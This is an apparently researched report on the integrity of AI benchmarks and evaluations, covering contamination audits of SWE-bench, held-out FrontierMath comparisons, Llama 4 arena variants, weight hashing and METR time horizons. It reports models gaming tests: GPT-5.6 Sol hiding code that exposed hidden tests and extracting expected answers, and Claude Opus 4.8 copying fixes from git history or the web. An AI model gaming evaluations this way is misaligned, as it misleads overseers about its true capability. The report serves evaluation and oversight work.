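SWE-bench, released in 2023, has the opposite custody problem because its tasks, solutions and tests have all been public from the beginning. The tasks come from bug reports and feature requests for 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes a set of tests it is not shown. Some tests check the fix itself, and the others check that the change has not broken anything else.

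OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and published the 500 best in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most developers then used it to report progress. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures.

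The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that the task description never mentioned. One task in Pylint, a code-checking tool, failed any solution that did not contain a function called get_annotation, a name the model could only guess or remember. In another 26, the tests were too broad. A task in SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests also covered two others. The remaining 7 had other faults.

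OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, and faulty tests are one reason for failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and that is a minimum because the engineers did not examine the other 362. The selection would also tend to miss tests so lenient that they accept wrong solutions, because models usually pass those tasks.

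If models could not pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django, a framework for building websites, had added this parameter around version 4.1. This proves that the model had learned about the project's history, as an experienced Django programmer might, but not that it had seen the answer.

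For more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full task, the original human fix and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. A judge model graded how much new detail each reply contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI staff read the examples the company published.

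All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model produced details of the report word for word, along with the fix and its line numbers, from only the task's ID number. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the prompt quoted a part of the report that nearly dictates the fix, so a good programmer could have written much the same code without having seen the original.

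The audit shows that exposure happened in all three companies' models, but it does not show how much of any score exposure explains. OpenAI gives examples but no count of affected tasks, and it provides no figures for its finding that exposed models were more likely to succeed. It ran the whole audit itself while competing with two of the companies whose models it tested. The tasks are public, though, so anyone can inspect the tests OpenAI criticises and try its published prompts on the same models.

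### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete fix. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

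This audit started from the whole benchmark instead of a list of failures. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined the code and tests for each one, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were classed as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the automated analysis, and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). The two reviews are a useful check on each other, but both covered only the flagged tasks, so neither would have found a broken task among the 445 that the filter passed over.

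If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may account for many of these passes. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Faults in SWE-bench Pro can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so a reader can't correct for them by adding a fixed number of points.

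An individual user's audit of the full set provides a rough outside check on the estimate. It put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, counting ambiguous reports and tests that were too narrow. Without the lenient tests, OpenAI's two methods give about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

### What each contamination check can show

An evaluator who suspects that a model has been exposed to the test questions can choose from six main checks. They differ in the access they require, and most are better at confirming exposure than ruling it out.

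A canary is a unique string that a benchmark's creators put in every file containing test questions. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove those files. Evaluators can ask a model to complete it, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, though that document may have been an article that quoted the string but none of the questions. Failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, since people often copy them without the string. A canary would also miss the original reports and fixes used in SWE-bench, which were on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

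Checking for text overlap means searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A match is the most direct evidence that a question was in the data, but usually only the developer can run the search, because companies keep their training data confidential. The search misses translations and paraphrases, and it cannot show whether the model learned anything from the text it finds. For SWE-bench, it would find many matches, because many developers train on the public projects that the test questions come from.

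OpenAI's audit relied on prompting models for memorised answers. This needs no access to the training data, so outsiders, including rival developers, can use the method. A recited answer is strong evidence that the model saw it in training if the prompt contained little of the answer, as with the task number given to Gemini. Failure to recite an answer is weak evidence that the model never saw it, because the model may still have learned enough from it to do better on the test.

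Evaluators can also rewrite the questions, changing names, numbers or wording while trying to keep the difficulty the same. If the score drops, the model may have depended on the original text. In the Pylint task, they could rename the function that the hidden tests look for. A model that remembered the old name would fail, but so would a model that had guessed it, so a drop on one task proves little. Rewriting can also accidentally make a question harder, and a model that learned the method from a leaked solution may do well on both versions.

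Questions newer than the training data avoid this difficulty, because the model cannot have trained on them. Evaluators compare scores on questions from before and after the date when the training data ends. They must trust the developer about that date, and a lower score on the newer questions may only mean that those questions are harder. The protection is also temporary, since the next model will train on later data. Someone may also have published the main idea behind a new question's answer years earlier, without the test writers knowing.

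The last check compares scores on questions the developer could see with scores on a held-out set. Unlike the first three, it measures how that access affects performance, and it requires only the model from the developer. It works only if the two sets are equally difficult and the held-out set is large enough.

### A held-out comparison worked through

FrontierMath allows such a comparison. On the base set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI withholds, or about 123 of 237 and 22 of 53. The difference looks like a sign that access helped. Its standard error is

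√(0.519 × 0.481 / 237 + 0.415 × 0.585 / 53) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14.7 points, so the difference is 10.4 ± 14.7 points. The true advantage could be anything from about −4 to +25 points. Epoch accordingly reports that the difference is not statistically significant. That does not show that access made no difference, because the data are also compatible with a large benefit.

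Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 53 held-out problems. With sets of these sizes, Epoch would have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage only if it is about 21 points or larger. To detect a true difference between 52% and 42% with the same reliability, Epoch would need about 390 problems of each kind, which together would be more than twice the size of the whole benchmark. The comparison also tests only the value of having the solutions, because OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems.

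In Tier 4, Epoch withholds some problem statements from OpenAI as well. Two OpenAI models unexpectedly did better on those problems than on the ones OpenAI had received.

| Model (Tier 4) | Problems OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". But Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference between that model's results on the two groups of problems, so the groups are probably not equally difficult. The held-out problems may be easier, or the errors that Epoch later corrected may have been mostly in the other group. Either could hide a benefit from access. A better comparison would include models from other companies, which had access to neither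 group. If those models showed the same gap, the problems would be the cause. If OpenAI's models did better than the others, relatively, on the 28 problems OpenAI has, access would be a likely explanation.

Testing also weakens the held-out set. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by typing the problems into the ChatGPT website, after its usual connection kept timing out. This sent the statements of the 20 withheld problems, but not their solutions, through OpenAI's servers before Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro. There is no sign that OpenAI used the statements. DeepSeek-V3.2's weights are public, so Epoch could avoid sending problems to the developer by running the model on another company's servers, which it did for data security.

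### Answers found during the test

Keeping test questions secret does not stop a model from looking up the answer while it works. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, it apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This was within the rules because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems are not public and models may look up mathematical papers. The answer still counts as correct, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have found the argument on its own.

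On SWE-bench Pro, the same behaviour defeats the purpose of the test, because the fix is on the internet. A copy of the project may also include the fix in its git history, the log of all changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from these logs.

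Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models, measured how common this was. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Cursor used an AI agent in June 2026 to review transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8. The agent found that the model had retrieved the fix from the git history or the web in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed the history, restricted internet access and tested again, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

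If 63% of the passes used a retrieved fix, those passes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the score, but sealing the sources lowered it by only 14. So the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. The re-test was needed to measure how much retrieval had raised the score, because the transcripts showed only how often it happened. Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding models, which is a reason for caution, but its own model's score fell by a similar amount.

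## Checking that the tested model is the released model

Even when test questions are kept secure, a score can mislead if the tested model is not the one released, as with OpenAI's o3. The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That case involved a popularity ranking rather than a safety test, but outsiders could test the released version themselves because Meta published its weights.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

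LMArena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. On 5 April 2025, Meta made the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model available for download. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

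The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon found Maverick performing differently on other platforms, even with Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers, and added the released version to its ranking, where it stood 32nd on 12 April. The 30-place gap may overstate the difference in quality, since neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores.

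In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised to please human voters. Meta replied that it tries out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality of the released model on services that were still adjusting their software to run it. Such faults can lower a model's scores, but the ranked version was still a different model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving to found his own company when he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used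 different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The published votes show that the experimental version differed in giving long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model fell only from second to fifth. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) also adjusted for emojis and tone, and the model again ranked lower than it did without adjustment. Length had by far the largest effect on votes, and emojis had almost none. A very positive answer beat a neutral one 64% of the time, but the analysis is observational, so it can't rule out that friendlier answers were also better.

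Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Providers could choose the best score and withhold the others. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points (a 95% margin of about ±20), the highest score would on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. Releasing that exact variant would not correct the error, because the score would be partly luck. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

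Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A provider that wants a score published at launch must confirm in writing that the pre-release model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the public version. Arena also marks pre-release scores as preliminary until it has enough new votes, which also addresses the role of luck in the best variant's score. The policy includes no method for detecting a difference between the models. With open weights, Arena can run the released files, but with a closed model it relies on the provider's confirmation and on voters noticing a difference.

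### The versions that safety evaluators receive

The version of a model used in safety testing normally differs from the released one. A developer that wants to fix problems before launch has to give evaluators access during training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company has given outside teams early checkpoints since GPT-4. Teams working on cyber and biological risks tested models both with and without safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI also had biology experts try their own scenarios on a helpful-only version.

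The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has collected the companies' own descriptions of the access they give outside assessors. For GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. The institute's record lists nine outside groups but not which versions each one tested, so a reader cannot tell how many tested a version close to the released model.

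Other developers' practices vary. UK AISI and Apollo Research each tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sent summaries of their initial findings to Anthropic, which tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own work on the snapshots and the final version. This connects the outside findings to the released model, but only through the developer's own work. Google's evaluators had a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. xAI told the institute that it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round of safety tests, but it did not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm this.

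A mismatch between the tested and released models can bias a safety result in either direction. Training after the test may make the model more capable, so the test understates the risk. It may also remove a fault that the evaluator found, leaving the published finding to describe a problem the released model doesn't have.

Contracts can make a mismatch difficult to report. Published excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with evaluators treat the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential. The term covers any version or snapshot that is not publicly available when the evaluator wants to publish. If OpenAI releases a different checkpoint from the one tested, the tested one remains non-public, and the evaluator needs written permission to publish the outputs that would show the difference.

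### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash or to reconstruct a model's weights from their hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of secret weights without revealing the weights.

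When testing begins, the developer runs the program on the weight files and sends the hash to the evaluator, who records it with the date. At release, the developer hashes the weights it is putting into service. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would take under 14 minutes to hash Maverick, whose 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each.

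If the hashes differ, the evaluator knows only that something changed. The cause could be another month of training or a new file format. Developers also often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run. This changes the hash even if no user would notice a difference. The developer therefore needs to record every conversion, with the hash before and after, so that an inspector with access to the files could repeat the conversion and get the same result.

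A more serious weakness is that an evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can't see which file is producing the responses. A developer could hash one model and serve another. Anyone can download and hash open weights, but for a closed model the hash is a formal statement by the developer. That statement still has some value, because a false one would be hard to explain if a regulator or court later examined the files.

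A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt, the harness or any filters that block requests and answers. These all affect the results, so each needs its own entry in the chain-of-custody record. The developer can hash them too, but the system prompt is short enough that an outsider could guess likely wordings and check each one against the hash. A developer that wants to keep the prompt secret should add a long random number to it before hashing and reveal the number only in a dispute. Filters are often separate models that the developer can update without changing the main one, so a filter's entry from the day of release may soon be out of date.

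### Comparing the answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only the model's answers. The test was designed to check companies that rent out open-weight models, but an evaluator could also use it to compare the tested version of a model with the released one. The evaluator sends a set of prompts to the version under test, several times each, and saves the answers. After release, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public version with the same settings.

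The comparison rests on a simple count. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, k(a, b) is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two versions on that prompt, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are separate answers from the tested version, y and y′ are separate answers from the released version, and E stands for the average. The overall distance is the average over all prompts. Suppose that two answers from the same version match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If the versions are identical, an answer from each will also match at 12 positions on average, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different versions match at only 9 positions, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

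The evaluator estimates each average from the saved answers, so chance will produce some distance even between identical models. To see how much, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two versions at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the versions differ.

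Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered by quantization, which rounds a model's weights, or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. They used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The median detection rate was 77.4%, though the test detected the mildest quantization much less often. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This is the most relevant result for pre-release testing, because the released model has likely been trained further than the tested checkpoint. In a harder variant that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always distinguished two different models unless both were from the Llama family, in which case it detected about three quarters of swaps.

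They then audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta had published, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each audit cost at most $0.93. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The team published its code and data, so others can repeat the analysis.

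A pass is moderate evidence that the developer did not alter the model. A model altered as in the simulations would pass with probability 0.226, and an unaltered model with probability 0.95. If an evaluator initially thought there was a 50% chance of such an alteration, a pass would lower that to 0.226 / (0.226 + 0.95), or about 19%.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One provider's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions, and a separate method of identifying models also indicated a mismatch. But the paper warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A service could use the real model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest,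 and so could a developer that recognised an evaluator's prompts.

A failed comparison also needs interpretation, because a detectable difference may be unimportant. In the 2024 audit, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test. An evaluator who compares a helpful-only checkpoint with a filtered product will also find a difference, even if the developer kept its promises. The comparison is useful only if the evaluator also collected answers from a version with the release's safeguards.

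### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Attestation links a hash to the machine that is answering. The machine's processor holds a secret signing key from the manufacturer and has a protected area, called a secure enclave, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The evaluator sends a fresh random number. The processor hashes the software in the enclave, that software hashes the weights it has loaded, and the processor signs both hashes together with the random number. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The random number stops the developer from reusing old signed hashes.

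If the evaluator gets the same weights hash this way during testing and again after release, it no longer has to trust the developer about which file is in use. But it must inspect the software, or trust someone who has, because a program could be written to hash one set of weights and answer with another. It must also trust the chip maker and the chip's resistance to tampering, since the developer usually has physical possession of the machine. A large model runs on many processors, and the guarantee must cover all of them. It would not cover a filter running on an ordinary server.

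*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends secure enclaves to protect confidential material when outsiders examine a model's internals. The same enclaves could also be used to check that the tested model is the released model. Hashing and signing take little computing compared with running the model, so the main expense is probably adapting the developer's systems to work inside protected hardware.

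A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt, and the evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. However, generating proofs takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving a single prediction by MobileNet, an image-recognition model small enough for a phone, took 41 minutes. Newer methods are faster, but generating a proof still takes far more computing than generating the answer.

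Evaluators could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the test. If a developer had used a different model for a share f of the answers, the probability that n checks would all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a share of 10%, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The developer would have to save the prompts, settings and random numbers used for every answer until the evaluator had chosen which ones to check. This would conflict with the no-logging agreements that protect the evaluator's questions, unless the saved data stayed encrypted under a key that the evaluator holds.

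### An example custody record

The example record below is invented, including the model and the evaluator. It covers a test of hacking skills, with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each.

| Field | Example entry | Dispute it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Model X, saved 3 March; weights hash 9f2c…41a7, supplied by the developer | Whether the released weights are the tested ones |
| Stage | Early checkpoint; about three more weeks of training planned | Whether the developer later presented this as a test of the finished product |
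| Conversion | Rounded from 16 to 8 bits for serving; new hash 77d0…c3e8 | Whether two hashes differ because of rounding or because of training |
| Safeguards | Helpful-only; all filters off | Whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of skill |
| Prompt and settings | System prompt hash 05be…9d12; temperature 1 | Whether the public version has the same instructions |
| Harness | Evaluator's code, version 2.3; 2.5 million tokens per attempt | Whether a later, higher score comes from a larger budget |
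| Access | Developer's servers, 10 to 21 March; no logging, by written agreement | Whether the developer could have read the questions |
| Questions | Hash of the 40 tasks; names of the four staff who had seen them; first sent out on 10 March | Whether a later model could have trained on them |
| Identity check | 25 prompts, ten answers each, saved on 10 and 21 March | Whether the model changed during testing |
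| Runs | 410 started, each with its own number: 391 scored, 9 crashed, 10 discarded after the repair of task 12 | Whether anyone left out inconvenient runs |
| Transcripts | 410 files with full chain of thought, held by the evaluator; hash of the set | Whether anyone edited or shortened them |
| Grader | Program version 1.1; a person re-graded 20 runs | Whether the scoring explains a difference |
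| Changes | 16 March: evaluator repaired task 12, discarded its first ten runs and made ten new ones | Whether a repair during testing affected the score |
| Retention | Developer keeps the checkpoint for 12 months | Whether a re-run is still possible |
| Release | 20 April; weights hash c81b…60fa; filters on; signed by the developer | What changed between the test and the launch |

Suppose the evaluator reports that Model X succeeded in 30% of attempts. After release, a university team gets 55% on the same tasks with the evaluator's harness but allows 10 million tokens per attempt. The hash of the released weights matches neither file in the record, so rounding to 8 bits does not account for the change in the weights. The filters on the released version are unlikely to have raised its score, so the most likely explanations are further training and the larger token limit. The record isn't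 enough to tell which, but the developer has kept the tested checkpoint, so the evaluator can re-test it with 10 million tokens per attempt. A score near 55% would suggest that the token limit explains the gap, and a score near 30% would suggest that further training does.

A record that only one party holds is weak evidence, because that party can revise it. The evaluator and the developer could each keep a copy and exchange signed hashes of the whole record at the end of each day, so that either could prove it if the other altered an old entry. They could also deposit the checkpoint with a neutral third party, much as anti-doping agencies keep sealed samples.

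The entries also differ in how far an outsider can rely on them. The evaluator produces the entries on the harness, the runs and the transcripts. But if it has only remote access, the entries on the checkpoint, the safeguards and the release are the developer's statements. The identity check is the only entry about the model that the evaluator can produce alone. In this example it covers only the helpful-only version, so it can detect a change during testing but not at launch. To cover the launch, the evaluator would also need access to the launch candidate, with its filters on, for long enough to collect another 250 short answers.

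## One model, several scores: METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3

Evaluators can publish very different scores for one model without making a mistake. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. All three came from the same runs, but the highest was more than twenty times the lowest because METR counted the model's cheating in three ways. In September, ARC Prize gave a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, two scores on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, using different software around the model for each.

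### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It is not the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, or uses estimates where it has no reliable times. The model then attempts each of about 230 tasks, typically six to eight times.

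METR next fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a note of 20 March:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and METR chooses h and β to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

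Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 attempts at one-hour tasks and 4 of 10 at eight-hour tasks. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t).

The left side is ln 4, or 1.39, for the one-hour tasks and ln(2/3), or −0.41, for the eight-hour tasks. The difference of 1.79 must equal β × ln 8, so β is about 0.86. For the one-hour tasks, ln t is zero, so ln h = 1.39 / 0.86, and the horizon is about 5 hours.

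A five-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of its attempts at five-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR happens to have at each length. METR estimates this uncertainty by recalculating the horizon on many random resamples of its tasks and attempts. The resulting 95% interval often runs from half the estimate to double it.

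### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness, and published three values for the model's time horizon.

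| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The other two values would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

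The earlier example shows how the values can differ so much. Suppose that in two of the six runs counted as failures on eight-hour tasks, the model had passed by cheating. If METR discards those runs, the model has 4 passes in 8 attempts and its horizon rises from 5 hours to 8. If METR counts them as successes, the model has 6 passes in 10, and the flatter curve does not cross 50% until about 19 hours. With 7 passes in 10, it would cross at about 210 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the crossing depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data, and a few runs can move it enormously. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

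Counting the cheating as failure also assumes that the model would have failed every time without the loophole, and counting it as success assumes that it would have passed every time. Cursor's re-test on SWE-bench Pro suggests that neither is likely, because Claude Opus 4.8 apparently still solved most of the tasks after Cursor removed the answers it had been retrieving. Discarding the runs assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve, but it may well cheat more when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain an interval that extends to more than five years of full-time work.

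METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Even under the strict rule, a run counts as a success if METR misses the cheating. METR also thinks that its prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could see a different rate in the same model.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement was too uncertain to support it alone, so it depends partly on the developer's figures. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

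### METR's re-analysis and its critics

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, as in the example above. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

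In its note of 20 March, METR then examined other choices an analyst could reasonably have made. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon estimate was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the end of the task range.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | 9 hours |
| The same steepness for every model | About 8 hours |
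| Correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for human times | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, a model with a better record surprisingly gets a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it and push the 50% point further out. Counting cheating on short tasks as failure could therefore have lengthened GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, so its 11.3 hours is not strictly a minimum. The third row deserves particular attention because this version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

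The private-only result resembles the held-out comparison for FrontierMath. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks came from a handful in machine learning. It passed four of these in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with at most 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon. That is plausible, since Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks elsewhere, but the evidence against contamination is weak.

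The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include some whose length METR has overestimated, which exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It considers the resulting estimate very rough.

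Outsiders have fitted other curves. Gus Hamilton used a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure at a task like a death in a medical study. METR applied the same curve, and its published figures imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for Opus 4.6, close to the original 12. The Weibull curve predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic one did.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more serious criticism. METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without intending to. The post also shows how the curve can misrepresent a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in around 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and in none at tasks of two to four hours, yet the fitted curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

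METR has conceded much of the point about precision. A main author of its original paper wrote in a January post published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, although the author still believes in the core results. According to the March note, task selection is the largest source of uncertainty, and reasonable changes to the analysis generally keep the horizon inside the published interval. This supports using the interval, but not the common habit of quoting only the central value.

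Another objection, from Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that the people whose times define the scale are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's correction for noise addresses the sample's size but not its bias. If the contractors are consistently slower than people who already know the work, as METR thinks likely, every model's horizon is too long.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

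ARC-AGI-3 is a capability benchmark, not a safety test. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar, turn-based environments that an agent must explore to work out the goal. The environments are small two-dimensional games without instructions. The score compares how many actions the model takes with how many people needed. ARC Prize used the same basic harness for every model.

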